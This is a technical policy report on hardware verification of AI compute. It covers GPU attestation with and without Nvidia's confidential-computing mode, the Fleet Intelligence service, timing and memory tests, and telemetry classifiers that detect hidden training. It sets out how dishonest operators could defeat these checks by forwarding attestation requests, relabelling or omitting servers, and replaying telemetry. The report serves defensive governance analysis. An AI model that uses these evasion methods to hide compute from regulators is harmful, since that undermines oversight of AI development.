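Identity, firmware and location are facts about the chip, but workload attestation concerns a program that someone loads later, so it needs a record that nobody on the premises can alter. With confidential-computing mode off, the firewall around the GPU's memory is disabled, and an operator could load an approved program, let the verifier record it and then replace it with another.

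The mode blocks that substitution on the GPU. The verifier also needs evidence from the CPU's trusted execution environment and evidence that the two processors are working together. Otherwise an operator could combine genuine evidence from one machine's GPU with genuine evidence from another machine's CPU.

Confidential-computing mode is designed to keep out the infrastructure's owner, who may not be the party the regulator wants to check. In one arrangement NVIDIA documents for AI labs running their own dedicated servers, the lab's software and administrators remain trusted, so a regulator who wanted to check the lab would need further safeguards against it.

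GPU confidential computing can cover eight GPUs in a server. Hopper does this through Protected PCIe, and Blackwell needs only the mode turned on. Intel lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and B200, and Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announces a library that collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and from the switches that connect them. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, and concluded that it suits small, single-GPU checks better than frontier training. The claim about multi-GPU support comes from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues and is out of date.

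O'Gara and colleagues attributed the old limit to hardware. They noted that the H100 has circuits that encrypt traffic to the CPU, and expected that secure work across several GPUs would probably require similar circuits for NVLink. Blackwell now has those circuits.

Ansari's conclusion about frontier training still stands, but for a different reason. A server with eight H100s running at their peak would take about 40 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Any training run that crosses the threshold in a few months therefore involves hundreds of servers, each with its own attestation. A regulator would have to combine these attestations and check that none was missing. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, since a developer could report some of its machines and conceal others. One solution they discuss is to encrypt the traffic between chips and use the keys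 to control which chips can join a cluster.

### Substitutes for isolation

A developer could avoid the need for isolation by giving inspectors access to its code and data, but few would want to. Ansari cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that detailed checks of a workload are currently impossible without that access.

Another approach is to give inspectors a chance of catching false records later. Under a proposal by Shavit that Ansari describes, firmware on the chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model being trained and compute a hash of it. Inspectors would then choose some of the chips and compare their logs with the developer's account of the training, using a cluster that both sides trust. The hashes would commit the developer to one account, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check whether it led from one snapshot to the next. This approach needs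 firmware that the verifier can trust, but it does not obviously need the mode. Ansari classes it as still requiring research, and Shavit acknowledged that secure and efficient versions of the protocols remained future work.

One of the main open problems that Baker and colleagues describe also assumes that a verifier can trust the chip's system software, and that this software can see the chip's memory and the programs running on it. The verifier must then confirm which code ran, and where the model and data were, even if the operator has tried to disguise them. Secure boot, in which the chip refuses to load unsigned firmware, and signed measurements would provide the starting point. Confidential computing would be most useful for protecting the developer's secrets during the analysis. Baker and colleagues include both in their on-chip approach, but they do not regard today's versions as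 good enough for a treaty, and they call for open, heavily vetted designs of each, along with protection against physical tampering.

A verifier could also monitor the chip's network connections instead of the chip itself. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes tapping the network to record its traffic. The operator commits to the records as they are made, and inspectors later examine a random sample in a facility with no outside connections. The design is meant to show, for example, whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' requests, and whether it runs only approved models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a related system that copies the signal with passive optical splitters. The system is meant to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust,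 so China would not have to rely on a key that Nvidia made.

These systems would work the same way with the mode on or off, as long as the operator disclosed enough for inspectors to interpret the traffic. So even checks on workloads need signed statements only in some designs. But because these systems need new equipment on site, they would not work for a policy that depends on sending out an update.

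A regulator who only wants to know whether a data center is training AI may not need the mode. Ansari reports that classifiers using data such as power use, network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

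### Counting operations

Confidential-computing mode disables the GPU's performance counters, but with the mode off they are exposed to the operator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that the H100 has no sealed log to keep a count safe. If the host altered a total before the GPU signed it, the signature would be valid but the total would be wrong.

O'Gara and colleagues' design for compute accounting uses a meter, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, in addition to the device key and signature. The meter could count clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and give a rough idea of how much work a chip has done. According to Ansari, a meter adapted from existing counters would be the cheapest to build but also the easiest to defeat. He sees it as suitable for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and prefers stronger hardware for treaties.

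Under offline licensing, another of O'Gara and colleagues' mechanisms, a chip would run only while it held a license for a set amount of work. The chip would check the regulator's signature on the license instead of producing its own, so the dependence argument does not apply. But it would need protected storage to keep the owner from replacing the regulator's public key, and a meter to determine when the license had run out. Deployed GPUs lack a trustworthy meter whether the mode is on or off.

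Regulators could instead rely on records to estimate how much computation each customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies do this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed used, the running time and the number of chips. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, the total is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. At 80 percent, it is about 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Billing records would show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but not the share of peak speed used. Where a cloud company cannot measure that share, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a default value or infer the share from power consumption. Customers could also divide their work among several cloud companies, so the estimates would be of limited use unless the companies shared them.

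## What evidence a GPU gives when the mode is off

A deployed Blackwell GPU will sign statements about itself even when confidential-computing mode is off, and Nvidia runs a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that requests a signed statement every day. Nvidia offers no comparable tool for Hopper, and it is unclear from public sources whether an update could provide one.

### Signed reports from Blackwell

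Nvidia has a library called Corelib for collecting attestation evidence from GPUs when the mode is off. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the library, Corelib finds the GPUs in a server, opens an SPDM session with their firmware and retrieves a signed report. The report contains the firmware measurements and the verifier's random number, and comes with the GPU's certificates. A verifier gets much the same material as it would with the mode on, but the owner doesn't need a confidential virtual machine or a reset. Blackwell is the only generation on Corelib's compatibility list.

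Nvidia's attestation software development kit (SDK), which uses Corelib, makes the same distinction. Nvidia requires a confidential virtual machine for "Confidential Computing" attestation, but only "a supported NVIDIA GPU" for what it calls general attestation. It dates version 1.0.0 of the SDK to January 2026. In *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a November 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone asked which GPUs could attest themselves, and the answer was "effectively just Hopper". Two years later, Nvidia's newest attestation service leaves out the Hopper generation.

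Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, which explains how to install the Fleet Intelligence agent, states that attestation "only supports Blackwell and newer GPUs, and applies to non-CC mode systems". Hopper owners can use the service without attestation. A GPU in the mode belongs to a confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia's driver has to stay off the host, so a monitoring program on the host probably can't reach the GPU.

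These details clear up an ambiguity in a December 2025 Reuters report, carried by The Standard, that location software would use the GPUs' "confidential computing capabilities". The software Nvidia later released uses the device key, the startup measurements and the signing firmware, and its attestation works only with the mode off. On a page for the service under its earlier name, GPU Health, Nvidia advertised that it "uses NVIDIA Confidential Computing" to verify GPUs, then described certificates on the device and the SDK. Nvidia uses "confidential computing" as the name of a product family as well as a setting, so a regulation that used the phrase would leave owners unsure whether they had to change anything.

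### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

The operator first installs the agent, a program that runs on each server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data but changes nothing on the host. The operator then creates a token on Nvidia's website and runs a command that exchanges it for lasting credentials. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent also stores the addresses where it sends data and an address where it gets the random number for each attestation.

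Once a day, the agent uses the SDK to request measurements from each Blackwell GPU, which signs them with its device key. The agent sends this evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with the reference measurements Nvidia generates when it builds each version of the GPU's startup firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

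NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, which include the overall outcome, the random number, and separate checks on the reference files for the startup firmware and the driver. A verifier could therefore tell whether the GPU's measurements were bad or the reference file was faulty.

The operator controls the schedule. Under the default settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide, the agent attests every 24 hours, updates its inventory every hour and sends health data every minute. The operator can have it attest as often as every five minutes, or turn attestation off by changing one setting. That suits customers who want to keep their own GPUs healthy, but a regulator would have to prohibit operators from turning attestation off, or at least require them to explain gaps in the record.

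A regulator has no access to the dashboard, but the operator can download an inventory report signed by Nvidia. The download contains a spreadsheet and a signature covering the spreadsheet's contents and the time Nvidia generated it. Anyone with Nvidia's public key can check the signature using a free tool, and Nvidia recommends the reports for audits and regulatory compliance. According to Nvidia's *Reports* guide, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced that exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the data the agent sent was accurate.

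### What a pass proves

A passed attestation check gives a regulator strong evidence that a GPU with a key Nvidia certified has answered a recent challenge, and that its firmware matches a version Nvidia published. To fake a pass, an operator would have to extract a device key or find a flaw in the firmware.

But Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another forum thread, a user studying Hopper's confidential computing reported that attestation still passed after they altered Nvidia's driver and loaded the altered version. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU also measures its startup firmware and its fuses.

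In a confidential virtual machine, the main processor's attestation can cover the GPU's driver. With the mode off, the host's driver has no such check, so a GPU that passes attestation may be running under a driver that the operator has rewritten. The driver also carries the GPU's health data to the agent, so a pass doesn't make the reported temperature, power or utilization figures trustworthy.

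A pass also doesn't show where the GPU is. Fleet Intelligence groups servers by "compute zone" and "node group", but Nvidia's *Inventory* guide shows that the operator supplies these labels through the agent, so an operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur". The agent can also connect through a proxy, as is normal behind a data center's firewall, so the network address Nvidia sees may not be the server's.

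Timing could give better evidence of location. Reuters reported that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compared its precision to that of other internet-based location services. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed the location function. Neither account specifies whether the GPU signs the reply that Nvidia times. If only the agent replies, the decoy that defeats unsigned pings would work here too. An agent in one country could forward the daily attestation request to a GPU in another, and the GPU's genuine signature would not show that the request had been forwarded.

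An operator can also leave GPUs out of an inventory report. Fleet Intelligence covers only the servers that the operator has enrolled, and one command removes a server. The operator can also filter the report by zone, group or tag. Nvidia would sign the filtered report too, so a regulator could receive an authentic file that left out an entire warehouse. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare the file with Nvidia's sales records and ask about every GPU that was missing.

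A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia sometimes repairs Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which involves programming fuses on the chip. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and Nvidia warned customers that drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change. A repaired GPU could therefore fail attestation with an error about mismatched measurements. The warning concerned Hopper GPUs, which attest themselves when the mode is on, but the same problem applies to any rule based on measurements. A regulator who treated every failure as a violation would penalize owners for having their GPUs repaired.

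### Why Hopper is left out

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs differ in attestation only when the mode is off. Every H100 has a device key, so missing keys don't explain the difference. With the mode on, an H100 attests itself in the same way as a Blackwell GPU, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* refers readers to the Hopper instructions because the steps and software are identical.

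An Nvidia official gave Reuters a partial reason, saying that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere. These features could be circuits that Hopper doesn't have, in which case no update would help, or firmware functions that Nvidia could in principle write for Hopper too.

In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100's internal design, only the SEC2 processor can reach the device key, and the driver sets up the SPDM session early in startup when the mode is on. Hopper's firmware may start the signing service only as part of that sequence. NVIDIA says no confidential-computing features are active when the mode is off, which is consistent with this explanation. But neither the reconstruction nor NVIDIA's description establishes whether the restriction lies in the firmware or the silicon.

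In *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, mark-cooper asked whether a GPU could sign a message with its attestation key without entering confidential-computing mode, so that its owner could prove that nobody had swapped the GPU. A respondent first recommended confidential computing. When mark-cooper asked again whether the hardware could do it, even if only Nvidia could write the software, the reply was "It can in principle."

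This is the most direct public evidence that an update might work, but it is a single sentence with no technical explanation. No one in the thread names a GPU generation, although the drawbacks mark-cooper wanted to avoid, a reset and slower traffic between the CPU and GPU, are known to occur on Hopper.

In the Reuters report, the official said that Nvidia was "examining options" for Hopper and Ampere, which may have meant signed attestation or only monitoring without signatures. Owners of both generations have since received monitoring without signatures. The agent's installation check accepts Ampere and Hopper GPUs, but Nvidia's current instructions still exclude Hopper from attestation.

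The limit seems more likely to be in firmware, or in what Nvidia has chosen to support, than in the silicon. The H100's protected processor can sign the chip's measurements when the mode is on, and it is hard to see why it would be physically unable to do so when the mode is off. But the hardware may well make the signing key available only when the mode is on, and only Nvidia knows whether it does. A government considering a retrofit should ask the company before writing a rule that depends on the answer.

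If Hopper GPUs could be made to give signed evidence with the mode off, Nvidia would need firmware that responds to attestation requests in that state, reference measurements for GPUs in that state, and a version of Corelib that works with Hopper. The firmware might be easy to distribute, since the driver loads part of the GPU's firmware each time it starts and an ordinary driver update could deliver that part. Operators would still have to install the update. If Hopper GPUs could not be made to do this, getting signed evidence from them would require turning the mode on at least briefly.

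### Other chips that sign

Other parts of an H100 server might also provide evidence about themselves. Nvidia equips some servers with external roots of trust, small security chips that measure a neighboring component and sign the result. The baseboard management controller can collect these signed measurements without the host's operating system. A dishonest operator would find them harder to block from the host, but the operator also controls the management network.

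NVIDIA lists reference measurements for the components that these security chips protect: the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the main processor's startup firmware and the switches that connect the GPUs. The list does not include the GPUs themselves. The document probably describes a different machine from the eight-GPU Hopper server, because it refers to two switches and that server has four.

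Some of Nvidia's networking hardware can also attest itself. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network adapters, the BlueField-3 data processor and the sixth-generation NVLink switch. A regulator could use a signed attestation to confirm that a particular network adapter was genuine and running known firmware. The regulator would learn little about the H100s in the same server, because an owner can remove a GPU and leave the adapter behind.

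Besides Corelib, the SDK can collect evidence through NVML, Nvidia's standard library for managing GPUs, but the instructions for attestation with the mode off do not list the GPUs that support this method. NVML probably cannot get a signature from a Hopper GPU with the mode off, since Nvidia would otherwise have had little reason to exclude Hopper from Fleet Intelligence, which relies on the same SDK. Anyone with an H100 could test this in an afternoon, and obtaining a signature would matter more than any of the indirect evidence above.

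### Telemetry and serial numbers

On Hopper, Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry, a running record of readings such as power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is. This helps find failing chips. It might also help a regulator notice that a supposedly idle cluster was drawing full power, if the operator was honest.

The readings pass through several programs on the operator's server before they reach Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide shows them going from the GPU to the driver, then through NVML to the DCGM monitoring service, and finally to the agent. An operator with full control of the server could alter them at any of these points. The operator could also change the network address setting for the DCGM service to direct the agent to a program that invents readings. The invented readings for power, temperature and activity would have to be consistent with each other,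 but an operator could record a real server for a week and replay the data with small changes.

A cloud company that bought 1,000 H100s and secretly sent 200 of them to China could still report plausible telemetry for all 1,000, and Nvidia's signature on the resulting inventory would be valid. If the GPUs were B200s, the missing 200 could pass the daily attestation only if the company kept forwarding requests to them.

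Serial numbers have the same weakness when they reach a regulator through the operator's software or a list the operator wrote. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* makes this point about cloud customers, who want to know that their work is running on the machine they were promised. Checking the machine's serial number confirms this only if the cloud company has accurately reported which machine it should be. A government usually has a better starting point because it can get the list of serial numbers from the seller, but it still needs to connect each number to a physical chip.

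In *GPU authenticity*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, the buyer of two second-hand H100s reported that the code the server read from the cards was for a different version of the H100, and that one screw on each card had an unfamiliar warranty sticker. The buyer asked whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished. The only way the respondent offered to authenticate the chip was to turn on confidential-computing mode and run the attestation.

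Even that would not authenticate the whole card. The respondent expected an H100 to pass if somebody had removed it from one kind of board, soldered it onto another and got it to work. This is a bigger problem for the buyer, who also wanted to know what had happened to the cards, than for export enforcement, where the chip matters more than the board.

### Inspections

Inspectors can check in person whether a server is where the operator says it is, without relying on the server's software. Nvidia now plans physical checks alongside its requirement that overseas GPU clouds use Fleet Intelligence, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

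Telemetry could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, starting perhaps with a cluster whose GPUs all report suspiciously similar temperatures. There, they could pick Hopper servers at random and have the operator turn on the mode, so that the GPUs had to sign. This would work only in servers with suitable processors, and each test would interrupt whatever the server was doing. For the rest, inspectors could use the returns that Avellar and Grunewald propose. Such an inspection would give stronger evidence about the chips it covered than months of telemetry would, but only for the day of the visit.

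### Timing and memory tests

A verifier can also learn about a GPU by giving it a task and timing the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests this idea without relying on the GPU's firmware, the host or any signature. Its premise is that a GPU secretly running another job will take longer to finish a task or run short of memory.

The study has four tests. The first, based on the proof-of-work puzzles that cryptocurrencies use, makes the GPU try many inputs until one produces a hash below a target value. The second is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed it up. The third makes the GPU multiply very large matrices on its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. In these three tests, the verifier sends fresh random inputs and checks both the answer and the time. It accepts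 that the GPU is available if the average response is fast enough.

The researchers ran the first two tests on an Nvidia T4, an older and much smaller GPU, and the third on an H100. They then ran language models on the same GPUs alongside the tests. On the T4, a model that occupied about 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash puzzles somewhat, and one that occupied about 9 gigabytes slowed them more. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix test on the H100.

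The fourth test checks where data is stored. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data that cannot be compressed. At unpredictable times, it sends a random number, and the GPU has to compute a hash of that number and the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 trials, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds. A signal in optical fiber takes about 200 milliseconds to travel halfway around the world and back, so the difference is large enough to detect over a long network connection.

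The memory test also detected a large model in practice. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen language model, the GPU could not hold both the model and the test data, so part of the data went into the server's memory and the response slowed noticeably.

Over a ten-minute run, the first three tests increased power consumption, and the hash puzzles and chained calculations noticeably slowed the language model running alongside. The memory test, which sent challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, had almost no effect on power consumption or the model's speed. But it occupied 60 gigabytes on a chip that typically has 80, so an owner who passes the test all day can use only a quarter of the GPU's memory for anything else. The test would suit a treaty under which a country declared some of its GPUs idle, but it would be a heavy burden on a company that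 was allowed to use its GPUs.

One source of error is chance, because the time to solve a hash puzzle varies widely. In the distribution the researchers observed, the standard deviation is as large as the average. Suppose an idle GPU averages two seconds per puzzle and a hidden job slows it by 10 percent, to 2.2 seconds. After 100 puzzles, the uncertainty in the measured average is still about 0.2 seconds, as large as the slowdown. Reducing the uncertainty to about 0.06 seconds takes about 1,000 puzzles, or more than half an hour of continuous work. The chained calculations give much steadier times, but they use the GPU's general-purpose cores and are less sensitive to a job that runs mostly on the tensor cores.

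The thresholds that would separate a busy GPU from an idle one have not yet been set, so the rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown. Even with thresholds, a slow answer would not show whether a job was forbidden, since a permitted job would slow the GPU just as much.

The verifier also cannot tell which GPU did the work. The study's fingerprint relies on small rounding differences between GPU models, so it can distinguish an H100 from a T4 but not from another H100. The study acknowledges that an owner could therefore pass the test by using a second GPU of the same kind. This is a serious gap if the regulator wants to know what one particular chip is doing. The tests might still work on an entire site if the verifier challenged every GPU at once, leaving no spare chips to answer for the busy ones, but only if the operator had no access to GPUs elsewhere.

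### Which evidence depends most on the operator

The table ranks these kinds of evidence from least to most dependent on an honest operator. Inspections rank above timing tests because an inspector can choose the chip and watch it, while a remote verifier must rely on the operator's claim about which GPU is responding.

| Evidence | What a dishonest operator could do | Available for Hopper with the mode off? |
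|---|---|---|
| Signature from the GPU | Refuse, leave GPUs out, or forward the request to another site | No |
| Inspection | Refuse entry, or move and relabel servers before the visit | Yes |
| Timing and memory tests | Use another GPU of the same model | Yes, in experiments |
| Telemetry | Invent or replay any reading | Yes |
| The operator's own list of serial numbers and locations | Write anything | Yes |

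The order would change if the visits were announced well in advance, or if a verifier could keep the operator from reaching other GPUs during a timing test. Telemetry also becomes more useful when the regulator can compare it with independent records, such as a utility company's electricity records.

### An invented fleet of 10,000 GPUs

How much of this matters to a regulator depends on the mix of chips. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs, 6,000 Hopper and 4,000 Blackwell, and has turned on the mode in 5 percent of each. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not an estimate of any real fleet.

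| | Hopper | Blackwell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode on, can sign in a confidential virtual machine | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Mode off, can sign through Fleet Intelligence | 0 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Mode off, no signature available | 5,700 | 0 | 5,700 |

Of the fleet's 10,000 GPUs, 4,300, or 43 percent, would give signed evidence. These are the 500 with the mode on and 3,800 Blackwell GPUs with it off. The other 5,700, all Hopper GPUs with the mode off, would give none. A regulator who assumed that GPUs sign only with the mode on would expect evidence from 500, or 5 percent.

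The regulator would need two channels to get signed reports from 4,300 GPUs. Fleet Intelligence attests only the 3,800 Blackwell GPUs outside the mode. Signed reports from the 500 GPUs in the mode have to come from inside their confidential virtual machines, which may belong to the operator's customers. If those customers had no duty to forward the reports, the regulator would have signatures from only 3,800 GPUs, and that number would fall with each Blackwell GPU that moved into the mode.

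More generally, if *b* is the share of the fleet that is Blackwell and *m* is the share of each generation with the mode on, the share that can sign is *b* + *m*(1 − *b*). Here that is 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.43. Doubling the use of the mode to 10 percent would let only 300 more GPUs sign, because the Blackwell GPUs already could. Replacing 2,000 of the Hopper GPUs with Blackwell would add 1,900. A firmware update that let Hopper sign with the mode off, if one is possible, would add all 5,700.

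Until then, the regulator could check the unsigned GPUs by sampling. Suppose that 5 percent of the 5,700 were missing. Inspectors who picked 59 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's sales records and insisted on attesting those chips on the spot would have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. If only 1 percent were missing, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

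## What remains unproved when the mode is on

If every operator had servers that supported confidential-computing mode and turned it on, the 5,700 Hopper GPUs in the hypothetical fleet that gave no signature could sign. A regulator could then check the identity and firmware of all 10,000 GPUs. It would still struggle to learn what they were computing, because Nvidia designed the mode to protect a customer's code and data from the server's operator.

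The mode protects a tenant, the customer renting the machine, from the operator. The tenant already knows what its program is and wants to be sure that nobody reads or changes it. A regulator doesn't know what the program is, and either the operator or the tenant might mislead it, with the tenant often having the stronger motive. When an AI lab runs its own servers, it is both operator and tenant, so the mode's main barrier only separates one of the lab's teams from another.

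| What the mode offers a tenant | What a regulator gets from it |
|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and runs known firmware | The same, if someone forwards the report |
| The operator cannot read the work | Nothing, and the regulator cannot read it either |
| The operator cannot alter the program | Useful only if the regulator knows what the program is |
| No promise that the GPU will respond | A serious gap |
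| No information about other machines | A serious gap |

The tenant has administrator rights inside its confidential virtual machine, so the mode protects a program that sends a regulator false reports as well as it protects one that sends accurate reports.

### Binding the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

The GPU's report covers neither the tenant's program nor Nvidia's driver, so evidence about both has to come from the CPU. The security firm CENSUS tested H100s on Google Cloud and warned in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that an altered driver could tamper with the encrypted session between the CPU and GPU even when the GPU's report showed no problem.

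Intel's processors supply the missing evidence in a signed statement called a quote. It contains a measurement of the virtual machine's startup firmware, registers that record software as it loads, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. The 64 bytes make it possible to link the quote to something else. Intel's service for checking both processors together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS made the link by hand:

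1. The verifier sends a random number to a program in the confidential virtual machine.
2. The program creates a new certificate, puts the random number and a hash of the certificate in the 64 bytes, and requests a quote.
3. The verifier checks Intel's signature on the quote and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
4. The verifier opens an encrypted connection, confirms that the other end uses the same certificate, and receives the GPU's evidence over that connection.

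*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a more compact method in which software places the GPU's report in the quote's custom field, so one signature covers both.

In both designs, software inside the virtual machine fetches the GPU's report. A program written to deceive could fetch a report from a GPU in another building and present it as local. A verifier can therefore trust that the report comes from the local GPU only as far as it knows what that software does. A cloud customer knows this because it built the virtual machine. A regulator would have to examine the tenant's software image in advance or require one that it had approved. Even then, some of the measurements would have to be taken on trust. CENSUS found that Google let customers check the virtual machine's startup firmware against a signed copy but did not publish the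 firmware's source code.

Engineers are still working out how to express the combined attestation result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's cloud. One optional field records whether the verifier could prove that all the components are bound to each other, and its value can be "unknown". The result describes the machine only at the time the verifier collected the evidence, and the operator must not attach another GPU afterwards.

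Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026) report in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* that no single signed document yet covers a whole server and its devices, so a verifier has to collect a separate response from each device and combine them. They propose that the server's root of trust sign one statement containing a hash of every device's evidence. Their draft protects against swapping one device for another, but it does not guarantee that a device is physically in the server rather than relaying its responses from elsewhere.

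### Silent chips and other machines

A tenant whose GPU doesn't respond to an attestation request can withhold its data and rent another. The designers could therefore leave availability out of the mode's guarantees, and Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. For export enforcement, the GPU that doesn't respond may be the one that matters most, but a GPU may also fail to respond because it is broken, unplugged or in storage.

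An honest owner can also miss a response. Intel relies on Nvidia's service to check the GPU in a combined request, and issues no result if that service is unavailable. During a long delay, the random number may expire, and the owner then has to start again. A regulator would have to decide how many missed responses to tolerate before sending an inspector.

In the design by Sun and colleagues, the software that gathers evidence from a server's devices cannot forge that evidence but can omit some of it. The signature on the combined statement does not prove that the evidence is complete, so the verifier needs its own list of what the server should contain.

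Evidence from one machine is also not evidence about any other. A lab with 10,000 attested GPUs could train a prohibited model on 5,000 others that it never disclosed. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer could prove that it had not done so by producing receipts for all the work in its data centers and showing that none of it contributed to a prohibited run and that the total adds up to the data centers' capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same argument in terms of time, requiring that too few chip hours remain unverified for a violation. Both methods fail if the regulator doesn't know how many chips there are.

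The receipts for each chip also have to be complete. Baker and colleagues outline a way to ensure this with secure boot that the owner can never turn off, so that a chip cannot work without producing a certificate. Confidential-computing mode does not guarantee completeness, because an operator can turn it off between checks.

### Relying on the manufacturer

Every check of a GPU depends on Nvidia. A verifier can compare the measurements itself, as Intel's optional local verifier does, instead of sending them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, but it still needs Nvidia's reference measurements and revocation checks.

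Firmware can have flaws even when its measurements match, and outsiders can't easily look for them because most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues found that some of the bookkeeping data for commands sent to the GPU stays unencrypted in shared memory, where a hostile host could reorder commands or cause some to be skipped. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

The combined check also requires a regulator to trust the CPU's manufacturer. According to CENSUS, Intel could re-sign an altered quote without invalidating the certificate chain, although CENSUS considers this unlikely. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Researchers with physical access to a server have defeated some of these CPU protections, and a data center's owner always has such access.

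Nvidia would also learn a good deal about its customers from routine attestation. In its terms of use, NVIDIA (2026) reserves the right to collect the network address a request comes from and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU, for purposes such as security and troubleshooting. An export agency might welcome such records, but foreign operators might see them as a reason not to take part.

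### What the cloud provider stops seeing

Some proposals for AI oversight depend on cloud providers noticing what their customers do. The mode works against these proposals because it is designed to keep providers from seeing that activity.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) shows how much a provider can learn from ordinary hardware readings. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They also tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference (running a finished model) or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Against families missing from its training data, the classifier averaged 92 to 95 percent, though it fell below 90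 percent on five of them.

Those results assume that a tenant controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the host and takes the readings. With the mode on, the driver that supplies the readings runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so the tenant could block or forge them. This puts the tenant in the position of a dishonest hardware owner, which Rahman and Tajdari treat as a separate, harder case. They say the method then needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

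The host can't easily get the readings another way. Gu and colleagues made about 4.2 million reads of the H100's control registers from the host. About 8 percent returned values with the mode off, but only 1,042 reads did with it on, and Nvidia has not documented what those registers contain.

Losing the GPU's performance counters matters less. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a proposed system that uses the counters to recognize inference, adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time. Few providers would therefore have run it continuously.

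The provider can still see how many GPUs a customer rents, for how long, how much data crosses the network and how much power the servers draw. Power draw alone may reveal some hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around the power cable, and fitted a model to the pattern of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When the training shared time with declared inference, the model caught all 188 episodes, after a median of three seconds.

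The method does not depend on the driver, so it should work with the mode on. But the monitor must start from an honest recording of the permitted work. If someone trains a model while the recording is being made, the monitor can miss later training. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 8,000 GPUs and a monitor on each would produce about 900 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would have to look for patterns across many GPUs.

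### Reporting agreed facts and nothing else

Supporters of confidential computing can fairly answer the complaint that it hides too much by pointing out that a protected program can compute and sign a fact both sides have agreed to share, without revealing anything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives cloud providers a large role in AI regulation, considers it undesirable for them to have direct access to customers' code and data. It suggests that customers use confidential computing to prove selected properties of their work to a provider or regulator.

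Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working example for safety tests. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. The auditor sends these, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment, and the developer sends its encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the score. Users can later get evidence that an answer came from the model version with that score.

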